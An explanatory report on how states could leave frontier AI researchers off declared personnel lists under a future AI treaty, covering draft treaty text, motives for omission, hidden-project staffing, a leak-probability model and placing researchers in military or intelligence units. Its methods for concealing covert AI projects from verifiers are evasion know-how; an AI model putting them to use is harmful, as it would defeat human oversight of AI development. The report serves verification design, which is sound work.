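# How a State Could Keep Frontier AI Researchers off a Declared Personnel List

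## What would a list of frontier AI personnel contain, and why might a state leave people off?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, and the work of building them. Several research groups fear that such systems could help terrorists obtain weapons, upset the military balance or escape human control, and have proposed international agreements that would limit this work or require states to report it. Rival states would want to verify each other's compliance. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another.

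Most proposals for verifying AI agreements start with compute, the computing power used to train, run and experiment on AI models, because the chips are specialised and large data centres are hard to hide. With a personnel list, each state would instead make a declaration, a formal statement to the other parties of who on its side does the work the agreement covers. A verifier, either the other state or an international body, would then check the list.

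Lists of frontier AI personnel are only a proposal, and as of early December 2026 no published agreement appears to oblige a state to name its AI researchers. In September the United States and China proposed a more modest measure, a system for alerting each other to AI incidents that threaten national security, as Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. Such alerts would not disclose who works where. In late November Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, surveyed ways the two countries might verify AI commitments and concluded that practical arrangements still need research, testing and talks with public authorities. The case for and against a personnel list must therefore rest on draft texts and on experience in other fields, such as nuclear inspection.

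### What an entry would hold

A minimal entry would give a person's name, employer, role and dates. For example, it might state that an engineer has run large training jobs at a particular company since March 2025. The name lets the verifier match the entry against other records, and the employer links the person to a place that inspectors can visit. The dates show when the person joined or left. The role matters most because it determines whether the person belongs on the list.

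A covered project is AI work that the agreement limits or requires states to report, and a covered person is someone whose role in such a project means that the state must name them. The agreement would also need a threshold of time, access or responsibility above which this duty applies, which could be half of a person's working hours or access to the model itself. Finally, it would need a look-back date, from which past work counts even if it was done before the agreement took effect. Without that date, a state would not have to list an engineer who left a covered project a week before the agreement took effect.

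Deciding whom the list should cover is difficult. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the employees who would know about a large undeclared computing site, including researchers and engineers, the officials who gave the orders, construction and maintenance crews, chip and electricity suppliers, and staff in finance, procurement and legal departments. A register limited to researchers would leave out most of these witnesses, but including them all would add many people who know nothing about AI, and the verifier would have to keep track of every one.

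One purpose of the list would be to give a baseline for spotting change. Suppose thirty specialists in training large models leave three companies within a few months, and the next declaration shows no new employer for any of them. The verifier would then have reason to ask where they went. It can start with a cross-check, which compares the declared list with a separate record of the same people, such as publications or company filings. Some of the thirty will turn out to have founded a start-up, moved abroad or retired. These are false alarms, meaning people whom the cross-check flags but whose departures have an innocent explanation.

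The list's other purpose is to give inspectors a pool of people to interview, so that they can choose whom to see instead of taking whoever the state presents. Nuclear inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already interview declared staff. But *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, is sceptical of interviews when the stakes are high, because a state can keep witnesses of a violation away from the inspectors or give the secret work only to people it trusts. The list has a similar weakness, because a cheating state has the most reason to leave off the people most worth interviewing.

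*Verification for International AI Governance* describes the general problem behind this. A state can show that a declared team exists by opening the office, producing the staff and explaining the work, but it has great difficulty showing that no other team exists. Compute partly avoids this problem because the supply of chips is finite, so the more chips a state accounts for, the fewer remain for secret use. The supply of experts is not fixed in this way. Baker and colleagues rate frontier researchers as only "somewhat" specialised to large-scale AI, reasoning that many people can acquire the skills. A verifier could therefore confirm every name on a list and still not know how many are missing.

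### The closest draft text

The closest text to treaty language is a full draft agreement published in November 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley that regards the development of superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest training runs and monitor medium-sized ones. It would also restrict certain research, since better methods could otherwise produce dangerous systems with less compute. Article VIII defines this "Restricted Research" to include better methods for training general-purpose systems, methods for training outside monitored sites, and advances in AI chips. The coalition would ban some of this research outright and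 permit some under monitoring.

Article IX covers checking compliance with those restrictions. Under its first paragraph, each state gives a domestic agency the job of staying in contact with researchers in areas adjacent to Restricted Research, punishing violations, and running a secure channel for people who discover a restricted result by accident. The second paragraph lists three international mechanisms. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics or now work close to them, possibly with the researcher's home state watching to prevent misconduct. An international body could monitor the same people's employment status. The United States and China could also place auditors inside selected high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories.

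Article IX says that verification "could include" the three mechanisms, and it does not use the word "list". But monitoring researchers' employment requires knowing their names, so it would need some kind of register. The domestic agency that already has to know these researchers would most likely compile it, so the state under scrutiny would supply the names. The article also sets no threshold or look-back date. "Previously worked" could mean last year or 2015, and "adjacent areas" could cover a large part of computer science.

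As a precedent for monitoring employment, Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 helped keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. It fits only loosely, because scientists had a reason to come forward when the centre had jobs to offer, and they have no such reason to join a register that a rival power inspects. The precedent for interviews is closer, since the IAEA's Model Additional Protocol of 1997 provides that inspectors looking for undeclared nuclear material may question a site's operators.

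Scher and colleagues think the field is small enough, with some thousands of researchers at the leading companies, for states to track a significant fraction of the top people. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* calls the monitoring of relevant people "likely infeasible". Following a few thousand known researchers with their governments' help is a large clerical task. The report's scepticism applies mainly to the separate task of proving that a government has no others, so the two sources disagree less than they seem to.

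### Where lists stand among other checks

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a later paper by the draft's lead author, catalogues 28 mechanisms. Eight are for finding covert projects, twelve for monitoring declared organisations, five for checking what declared chips are doing, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. A personnel list is not one of the 28, but the twelve for declared organisations depend on something like it. Scher writes that an agreement would likely require "high-risk" organisations and individuals to declare themselves and accept monitoring. High-risk here means relatively likely to carry out restricted research that matters, either because their lawful work resembles it or because they have the skills and resources to do it. The monitoring could include software on work computers, advance review of research plans,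 and periodic statements in which five or more employees from different divisions attest that no restricted research is under way.

If researchers must register themselves, each missing person has personally broken a rule, and a state that wants to hide a team needs every member to cooperate. If the state compiles the list instead, a few officials can leave people out, and those people may never learn of it.

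A list is also more useful against some violators than others. Scher considers three kinds: secret state projects, established companies that mostly obey the law, and independent researchers with few resources. A list works well for the companies, which are known and have payrolls. For secret state projects, Scher has the most confidence in whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. The list helps indirectly there, because evidence from those sources can show that a state's declaration is false.

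Baker and colleagues describe the same dependence. They propose six largely independent layers of verification for large-scale AI. Three rely on technology in or around the chips, and three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews of personnel, and national intelligence work. The personnel layers are all based on the premise that a large group finds it hard to keep a secret. They need little new technology, so states could start them quickly. The inspected state might have to send relevant employees on regular visits to a building that the verifier controls, so that whistleblowers do not stand out from their colleagues.

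Someone has to decide which employees are relevant, and Baker and colleagues consider in a footnote how a verifier could respond if the state lies about this. The verifier could compare the listed names with publications and social media, test whether each person knows what their job would require, and check whether the number of people in a role is normal. They add that members of an incomplete or fake group could expose the deception themselves, but this works only if the people on the list know about those left off. A state could largely remove that safeguard by keeping its secret team in another city under other managers. Baker and colleagues concede that strict compartmentalization and loyal staff might defeat the personnel layers altogether.

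### Three ways to be missing

The simplest kind of omission is concealment, in which the state knows that a person does covered work but does not name them anywhere in the declaration. To find that person, the verifier needs a record that the state does not control or forgot to remove them from, or someone willing to talk.

A state can also misdescribe a person's job. The person may have a known employer and a public career, but a specialist in training large models is described as a database engineer or a medical imaging researcher. They may even be on the list, under a role that attracts no interest. The checks that Baker and colleagues suggest suit this case well, because an interviewer who knows the field can often tell whether someone does the job they claim to do. But misdescription has an advantage for the state, because if the verifier objects, the state can call the matter a difference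 of interpretation, which it can't do when a whole team is found in an unlisted building.

A state may also leave someone off without breaking any rule, because the agreement's definition doesn't cover them. For example, an engineer might spend 40 per cent of the week on a covered project when the threshold is 50, or might have left before the look-back date. Cross-checks won't expose a breach in these cases because none has occurred. If a verifier finds a group of such people, the remedy is to change the text of the agreement.

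It can be hard to tell whether a state has misdescribed researchers' work or lawfully left them off the list. Under Article VIII of the 2025 draft, research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis or industrial automation remains unrestricted as long as it does not advance general capabilities towards superintelligence. A team might develop a more efficient training method for a drug-discovery model. The restriction would cover the team only if the method would also improve a general-purpose system, and the members themselves may not know whether it would until somebody tries. Scher and colleagues would have a standing international division rule on such questions and revise the categories as the field changes. Until the division rules, a state could omit the team in good or bad faith, and its paperwork would look the same either way.

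### Why a state would do it

The obvious reason to leave people off the list is to cheat. A government may sign the agreement in order to slow its rival while its own hidden team keeps working, because it expects to gain a military or economic lead. It needs to keep the team's names off the list because they would lead inspectors to the project.

Another government may want to keep the agreement but expect the other side to break it. Scher and colleagues write that parties may worry that others will hide research, and that small efforts with a few researchers and ordinary hardware would be hard to detect. A cautious state might then keep a reserve group undeclared so that it doesn't have to start from nothing if the agreement collapses. To the other side, this reserve would look the same as cheating, and discovering it would justify keeping a reserve of its own. Both states can end up in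 breach even though neither wanted the race to continue.

A state may also leave people off the list to protect secrets that the agreement permits. Armed forces and intelligence agencies will keep using AI for lawful purposes, and an adversary could learn a good deal about what they are building from a list of their specialists with roles and dates. *Verification for International AI Governance* treats this as a trade-off between transparency and security, and includes the detailed activities of key personnel among the things that a state may refuse to reveal. It gives the example of Iraq, where Saddam Hussein kept obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that they would expose his security apparatus and that foreign powers would use the knowledge to attack his regime. Inspectors who took every obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons would have been wrong in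 at least some cases.

The last motive is to protect the staff themselves, and there is current evidence for it. China reportedly stopped senior AI engineers from travelling abroad because it feared that Western companies would hire them away (ChinaTechNews, *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules*, 2026). In September it introduced border rules that let it stop citizens from leaving over illegal activities that threaten national or industrial security (ABC News, *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export violations*, 2026). The Slovenian magazine Monitor reported that start-up founders, company managers and leading researchers at firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba need Beijing's approval even for short private trips, and that the travel lists now include their spouses and children (*Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino*,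 2026).

So at least one major AI power seems able to list its most important AI personnel, and seems to regard their contact with foreigners as a danger. Under the 2025 draft, the international body would pass every declaration and register it receives, unfiltered, to both the American and the Chinese verification efforts. A government that requires its engineers to get permission for holidays abroad will not readily give their names, employers and job titles to the country it suspects of recruiting them. These details could also help someone who wanted to attack the engineers.

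A verifier who finds a name missing will seldom know which of these motives explains it, but the agreement can make the motive matter less. Baker and colleagues point out that refusing to cooperate can count as a procedural violation in itself, even if no one proves that forbidden work took place. On that approach, leaving a covered person off the list is a breach even if that person's work is legal, and the motive affects only how the other side should respond.

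## How many people would a hidden project need?

A state that runs an undeclared AI project has to keep everyone who works on it off the personnel list, and any of them might talk. Colleagues and competitors will notice if 2,000 specialists disappear from a country's AI companies, but the loss of 40 may look like ordinary turnover. Secret programmes don't publish staff numbers, so any estimate has to start from the size of the teams behind public models and then adjust for what a hidden team could do without.

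### The credits on public models

Developers often publish the names of the people who worked on a model, and some list a core group separately. The counts below are for six well-known models released between 2023 and 2025.

| Model | Developer | Core contributors | All named contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini | Google | 712 | 1,254 |
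| GPT-5 | OpenAI | – | 470 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | – | 199 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | – | 168 |

The largest total is more than seven times the smallest, partly because companies credit people differently. A person listed can have worked full-time for two years or spent a week testing. DeepSeek included data annotators and business and compliance staff among the 199 people it listed, and another company might leave them out.

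These counts are too high in one respect for a verifier estimating the size of a hidden team, because they come from public models, which have customers. OpenAI needs people to build the product, keep it running for millions of users and prevent misuse. A government project with a few hundred users in one ministry could skip most of that work.

The counts also miss a lot of labour. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on Microsoft's computers, but its list of 287 contributors does not include the Microsoft engineers who built and ran them. Such lists also usually omit the outside contractors who label data and the people whose earlier work the team reused. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, has an architecture close to the one DeepSeek had already published, so people on DeepSeek's list did some of the work behind it.

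The two Chinese totals suggest that fewer than 200 people can build a model near the frontier of its day if they work inside an established company and can draw on methods others have published. A secret project starting from scratch might need more people.

### The people who are hard to replace

Only some of these contributors have rare skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that the group critical to frontier development probably numbers in the hundreds. They also estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and that millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. David Luan, a former OpenAI executive who later ran an AI laboratory at Amazon, put the critical group lower, at "sub-150".

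Aaron Scher also thinks that if the top 500 researchers stopped working on frontier AI, progress in algorithms might slow to about a third of its current rate. He calls this a gut estimate, and no experiment supports it.

The guess is encouraging for a verifier, because 500 people are much easier to track than 5,000. But it also implies that everyone else together still produces a third of today's progress. A state could leave its most famous scientists in their public jobs and staff the hidden project with less prominent people. That team would progress at far less than a third of today's pace, because it would lack the thousands of colleagues and the enormous amount of compute that contribute to that third.

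Whether a slower team is a worry depends on the project's purpose. Inventing better training methods probably requires some of the 500, but scaling up a published method while the agreement stops everyone else from doing so requires competent engineers and a lot of chips.

The number of people needed also depends on how many chips the project uses. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had produced about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. A handful of researchers could do such work in an ordinary office. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them at scale takes much more compute. At that stage the project needs a data centre, and therefore builders, technicians and electricity suppliers.

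A hidden project also needs people who are willing to join. Scher expects criminal penalties would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. The estimate is probably least reliable for secret state projects, because a government has no reason to prosecute researchers for following its own orders.

### What AI agents do to the headcount

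The teams in the table relied mostly on human labour. Since then, AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, have taken over part of the work. Until June 2026, OpenAI's research staff worked more hours than their agents ran. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

In OpenAI's November follow-up, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, the average had reached 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results. Between March and October, the share of delegated tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23 to 46 per cent for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for work of four to eight hours. Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning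 what to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed. Agent workdays, which count running time, are an even weaker measure, because a day an agent spends on a dead end still adds a workday to the total.

The most direct evidence on staffing comes from a survey in the same study. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40 per cent. Taken literally, that would shrink a team of 200 to 120. But the question was hypothetical and covered a short period, and OpenAI did not test the answers by reducing any teams.

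Agents also reduce the need for support staff, who are among the many smaller contributors listed in a model's credits. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding office hours.

Other companies' figures support this. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings itself, which is a reason for caution. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), and thought AI assistance explained most of the speed-up. The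 assessment had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The industry as a whole showed less sign of acceleration. In August the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, noted that independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up in AI capabilities. But even without faster progress, a hidden project could use agents to work at the old speed with fewer people.

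### Who would still have to be there

At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. Only a tiny share of what the company's agents write is planning at that level. The agents also need steering. In the six months to July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

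*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). A hidden project would therefore still want inference specialists, but it could leave much of the overnight monitoring of training runs to software.

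There is more disagreement about whether agents can supply the ideas. OpenAI's researchers complained about their agents' judgment and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the study sampled. But they also reported that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one had "no confidence" that the human edge would last. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes experiments in which frontier agents still found such research hard, but its findings are tentative and its sample is small. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to surpass people within a few years at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips together, which would make good ideas worth more than good execution.

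If Lambert is right, the people who remain will mostly be senior researchers with a record of good ideas. They tend to have publications, former students and a reputation, so their absence is easier to notice than a junior engineer's. But there would also be far fewer absences to notice.

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay about companies that might hide very rapid AI progress, describes a scenario in which a very small group of scientists directs thousands of AI workers. The company moves the junior staff replaced by AI to other teams, because a mass departure would look suspicious. If a state did this, the junior staff could appear on the personnel list with accurate job descriptions, and a verifier who checked them would find nothing wrong. The essay rates such a secret project as somewhat unlikely, partly because foreign intelligence agencies would probably find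 it and the data centres would be hard to hide.

Those data centres matter more as agents replace staff, because a hidden project then needs more compute, as well as a model good enough to do the work. Scher points out that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, especially small models that run on consumer hardware. But intensive monitoring meets fewer legal and moral objections when it is applied to AI systems than to people.

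A reasonable guess from this evidence is that 100 to 200 technical staff would be enough for a state that already has the chips, a capable model and published methods to build on. It would also need people to build, power and guard the data centre. The number of technical staff needed is likely to keep falling as AI does more of the research. IFP cites a simple METR forecast in which AI performs over 99 per cent of AI research and development tasks by 2032, and OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

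### Could that many people keep quiet?

Many people assume that a large group cannot keep a secret for long. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to quantify this to test theories such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings.

The model starts with *p*, the chance that any one person exposes the secret in a given year, whether on purpose or by accident. If *N* people know the secret, the chance that none of them exposes it that year is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Grimes uses this as the yearly rate of a Poisson process, the standard way to model rare and independent events. The chance *L* that the secret is out within *t* years is then:

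L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

To estimate *p*, Grimes took three real secrets that insiders exposed and assumed that each had at least a 50 per cent chance of being exposed by the time it was. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had 30,000 staff and kept its PRISM surveillance programme secret for about six years, which gives a *p* of 4.09 in a million. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, gives 4.20 in a million. A scandal over unsound forensic work at the FBI involved about 500 people over six years and gives 245 in a million. Grimes used the lowest value for the main results, to favour the conspirators.

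The next table applies the lowest and highest values to a secret that lasts five years.

| People who know | Chance of a leak, p = 4.09 in a million | Chance of a leak, p = 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.3% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 66% |
| 5,000 | 9.6% | 97% |

Grimes concludes that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable". At the low value for the leak rate, 1,000 people would take about 170 years to reach a 50 per cent chance of a leak, which hardly supports that conclusion for a project of a few years. The conclusion is a much better fit for the paper's hoaxes, such as a faked moon landing, which would have involved up to 411,000 NASA employees. It also reflects a strict standard, under which a secret is untenable once the chance of a leak passes 5 per cent. At the same low rate, a group of about 2,500 reaches that point in five years.

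The low value is doubtful because it is based on the assumption that everyone at the NSA knew about PRISM. Grimes accepts that the number who knew was probably much smaller. If only 1,000 people had known, the same calculation would give a *p* thirty times higher, and a team of 150 would have about a 9 per cent chance of leaking within five years.

All three cases are secrets that came out, which pushes the estimate in the opposite direction, because a state programme that never leaked cannot appear in the data. *Do conspiracies tend to fail*, a philosophical critique, calls Grimes's study "seriously flawed in multiple ways" and argues that nobody knows how many covert operations succeed. Grimes acknowledges the possible bias but thinks his other assumptions more than offset it. Three cases with a sixtyfold spread between them are not enough to settle the disagreement.

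Grimes also assumes that a single leak is enough to end a secret, which the paper's own examples contradict. Frederic Whitehurst, an FBI scientist, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about the bureau's forensic work years before the scandal became public in 1998. People raised ethical questions about the Tuskegee study in the mid-1960s, but it wasn't exposed until 1972. A leak from an AI project might also fail to end the secret. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that the public could dismiss an employee's warning as more AI hype.

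The original model also had a mathematical error. It let the total chance of exposure fall as conspirators died, although an exposed secret stays exposed. Grimes corrects this in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, by adding up the risk over time. The result for a group of constant size is unchanged, so the table above still holds. But a real project has turnover, and people who leave still know what they worked on. If a team of 150 replaces 30 people a year, 270 people will have learned the secret by the start of its fifth year.

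The model gives everyone the same *p*, but Baker and colleagues point out that loyalty matters as well as numbers. A government can choose people it has already vetted, pay them well and watch them closely, which is easier with 150 people than with 5,000. It could reduce the risk of a leak further by dividing the work so that few of them understand its purpose. The risk would be higher if researchers joined under pressure or came to think the project was dangerous. Grimes suspects that lasting secrets owe more to small numbers than to unusually discreet people. A small, well-vetted team has both advantages, and automation makes such a team more practical.

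Grimes deliberately left out the chance that outsiders discover the secret, to show that huge hoaxes would collapse even without investigators, who would only speed up the collapse. *L* is therefore the chance that a project is exposed through insiders alone, and a verifier would still need to add the chance that inspectors or intelligence agencies find it. Suppose, for illustration, that outside methods such as satellite images, chip records and checks against the personnel list had a 10 per cent chance of finding a hidden project each year, or 41 per cent over five years. Adding the risk of a leak from a team of 150 barely changes the five-year figure at the low value of *p*, but raises it to 51 per cent at the high value.

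## Could researchers be placed in military units or intelligence agencies?

A government could most easily hide a team of 100 to 200 technical staff by employing them in the armed forces or an intelligence agency. These organizations already vet recruits and punish people who talk about their work, and their staff lists are normally secret. A verifier would want to know why an AI company refused to name its senior engineers, but would learn nothing new from an intelligence agency's refusal, because intelligence agencies have always refused such requests. The government wouldn't need a cover story, because the posts would be real and protected by secrecy laws older than the AI agreement.

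A state can place researchers in military units or intelligence agencies in several ways, which affect the personnel list differently. In a full transfer, the researcher leaves the company and works only for the military. The company's next declaration drops the name, and the verifier may ask where the researcher went. In a secondment, the researcher stays on the company's payroll but works for the agency for a fixed period, so the declared employer is correct but the declared role is out of date. A reservist keeps the civilian job and serves part-time, or full-time when the military calls. The list can then have the right name, employer and job title but omit the covered work the researcher does as a reservist.

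### Soldiers at Los Alamos

The US Army put many technical staff in uniform during the Second World War. By 1943 the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, could find few trained scientists except junior ones, many of whom could be drafted. That May the Army created the Special Engineer Detachment, which let qualified soldiers work on the project instead of going into combat. According to *The Army and the Origins of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025), by the US nuclear weapons agency NNSA, the detachment had more than 3,000 soldiers by 1945, including 1,800 at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb.

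The Army's Special Engineer Detachment started with 334 men, according to *Special Engineer Detachment*, a short history from the Y-12 uranium plant at Oak Ridge. At the height of the war effort, 42 per cent of the workforce at Los Alamos wore Army uniform, but many of them were not doing science. *Engineers behind the Manhattan Project* (Spivey, 2025) describes another Army unit of nearly 500 people who ran the laboratory's power plants, garages and mess halls. Even in the Special Engineer Detachment, only about 29 per cent had college degrees, and the work ranged from bomb design to inventory control.

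Senior scientists were less willing to enlist. Robert Bacher, who headed the experimental physics division, and other Los Alamos scientists refused to wear a uniform and worked there as civilians, according to *Scientists in uniform*, a laboratory article copied on Sciencemadness. The Army was therefore better at supplying engineers and technicians than at enlisting leading researchers. A modern project might gain less from enlisting its staff, since AI agents are taking over some of the junior work and the people it still needs are the most able to refuse.

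An inspector who saw "9812th Special Engineer Detachment" on a 1944 personnel list would have learned almost nothing about what its members did. Even the unit's size is disputed. *SED Alumni*, an abstract for a physics conference talk, says the Los Alamos contingent never exceeded a few hundred. The official figure of 1,800 is more credible, partly because Y-12's history draws on the detachment's own 1945 yearbook. If accounts written decades later can differ this much, a verifier would struggle to estimate a secret unit's size from outside.

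### Chinese scientists who disappeared

China's nuclear weapons programme recruited eminent scientists as well as junior ones. The physicist Wang Ganchang worked at the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, a Soviet centre run jointly by several socialist countries, where he led the group that discovered a new particle in 1959. He left on 22 December 1960, according to JINR's *Remembering Founders*, and joined China's atomic bomb project under the name Wang Jing. In a Chinese popular-science newspaper, 毛 and 张 (2025) write that his real name then disappeared from the scientific world for 17 years.

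Wang's family did not know what he was doing. In *我愿以身许国* (逯), a Chinese television script, his son recalls that when neighbours asked where his father had gone, his mother replied that he was "in the mailbox", presumably because the only address they had for him was a postal box. Wang got his own name back in 1978.

Deng Jiaxian took charge of the bomb's design in 1958. Liu reports in *How China's 'father of 2 bombs' only emerged from the shadows* that Deng could not tell his family what the work was or where he would be. The public learned his name only a month before his death in 1986. Yu Min was central to the hydrogen bomb, and his name was also a state secret for decades. AFP's *Chinese H-bomb physicist gets top award* (2015) says it was declassified in 1988, but Caixin Global's *China's 'Father of the H-Bomb' Dies at 93* (2019) gives 1998.

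These men were part of a much larger movement of staff. Wang (2010), in *Physics in China in the Context of the Cold War, 1949-1976*, found that more than a thousand scientists and technicians moved from one physics institute to the new Nuclear Weapons Institute over several years. In the early 1960s, half to two-thirds of the scientists and engineers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences worked on national security projects.

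The physics institute came under the joint control of the academy and the Second Ministry of Machine Building, which was responsible for the atomic bomb. This resembled secondment, because a list could have correctly named the academy as a scientist's employer even if the ministry directed the work. During the Cultural Revolution, the government went further and placed the academy's defence-related institutes under a national defence commission to protect them from political violence. By 1966 the academy bureau that oversaw these institutes had 11,328 scientists and engineers. A government could use a similar reorganisation to take a whole laboratory off a civilian list without moving its staff.

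China kept these names secret at a time when it had no independent press and scientists left fewer public records. An established AI researcher today often has papers, published code, recorded talks and former colleagues in several countries, so a false name would be harder to maintain. Recruiting people before they become known avoids much of this difficulty. The members of Deng's first team were recent graduates with an average age of 23, according to the same South China Morning Post article. Few people outside their families and universities would have noticed they were missing.

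### Researchers who keep their civilian jobs

Some technology executives now hold military posts openly. In June 2025 the US Army set up Detachment 201, a reserve unit whose members advise senior officers part-time without leaving their companies. The US Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) names the first four members as Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former chief research officer of OpenAI who was advising Thinking Machines Lab. All four became lieutenant colonels.

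Three more tech executives joined Detachment 201 in June 2026, including Serkan Piantino, a co-founder of Facebook AI Research. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) lists some of the first group's work, such as analysing data on munitions supply and helping to plan for autonomous systems and defences against drones. Detachment 201 makes it normal for a senior figure in AI to hold a military commission, but it is not an example of concealment, because the Army published everyone's name and none of this work involves training a frontier model. The Army has also cut the time it takes to bring in such specialists from more than 18 months to about six months.

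An Israeli case comes closer to what a verifier would fear. The Guardian's *Israel/OPT* (2025) reports that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency, built a tool similar to ChatGPT and trained it on intercepted Palestinian phone calls and text messages to understand spoken Arabic. The project began before the war in Gaza. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the unit sought help from Israelis who worked on language models at companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*. Industry experts began enlisting in the unit as Israel called up its reserves. A security source told the magazine that they brought knowledge previously "accessible only to a very exclusive group of companies worldwide".

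An intelligence agency thus got experienced model builders without having to hire them permanently. Building a model for Arabic surveillance is a much narrower task than building a frontier system, so the case doesn't show that reservists could do the latter. It took place during a mass mobilisation, when many people leave their jobs at once for reasons unrelated to AI. A verifier would find it very hard to pick out a few dozen model builders among them, and most of its flags would be false alarms.

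A declaration threshold of half a person's working hours would also let a state lawfully omit a reservist who serves one day a week. But replacing 150 full-time staff in this way would take 750 reservists, any of whom might talk. Under Grimes's formula, having 750 people instead of 150 raises the chance of a leak within five years from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent at the low leak rate, and from 17 to 57 per cent at the high one. A state would do better to use reservists only for the rarest skills and give the rest of the work to full-time military staff.

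### How other treaties handle military secrets

Governments have sometimes let rivals inspect highly sensitive military sites. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes agreements under which the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, reported the numbers, types and locations of the nuclear weapons that the treaties limited, including the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Each side checked the other's reports with satellites and on-site inspections. However, these treaties counted weapons, whereas a personnel list would have to track researchers, who can change employers or work on more than one project in a day.

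The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, to keep their weapons, but requires its other members to accept international inspections. The United States and China are also the two countries most likely to lead an AI agreement. Since they are used to a nuclear treaty that leaves their weapons laboratories largely alone, they may expect an AI agreement to do the same.

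The older inspection system under that treaty concentrated on declared nuclear facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones, as Baker notes, although no state completed a nuclear weapon at the facilities it missed. Iraq came close despite inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system considerably. Additional Protocols, a later type of agreement, made it politically easier for inspectors to investigate suspect sites. An AI agreement that checked only the names a state chose to provide would repeat the older system's mistake.

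The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors wider access. Member states can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse, and inspectors can interview the staff. But Scher notes that no state has ever requested one, so nobody knows how well it would work at a secret military laboratory. Inspectors also need a suspect site to visit. A challenge inspection could help them investigate a data centre on an army base, but they would have much less to go on if the state had placed a few dozen researchers in a defence ministry's offices.

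### What a military exemption would cost

An AI agreement might excuse states from naming military and intelligence staff. If the verifier asks where thirty missing specialists have gone, the government can say they have joined the defence ministry and decline further questions. It has told the truth and kept to the agreement, but the verifier still doesn't know whether the thirty are working on battlefield translation or a banned training run.

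Without the exemption, the government would have to name the specialists who do covered work. Refusing to name them or lying about them would itself be a breach. The verifier could also ask to interview them. Under the exemption, the verifier could ask to interview only people it had identified by other means, and the government could reply that the verifier had no right to ask about their posts.

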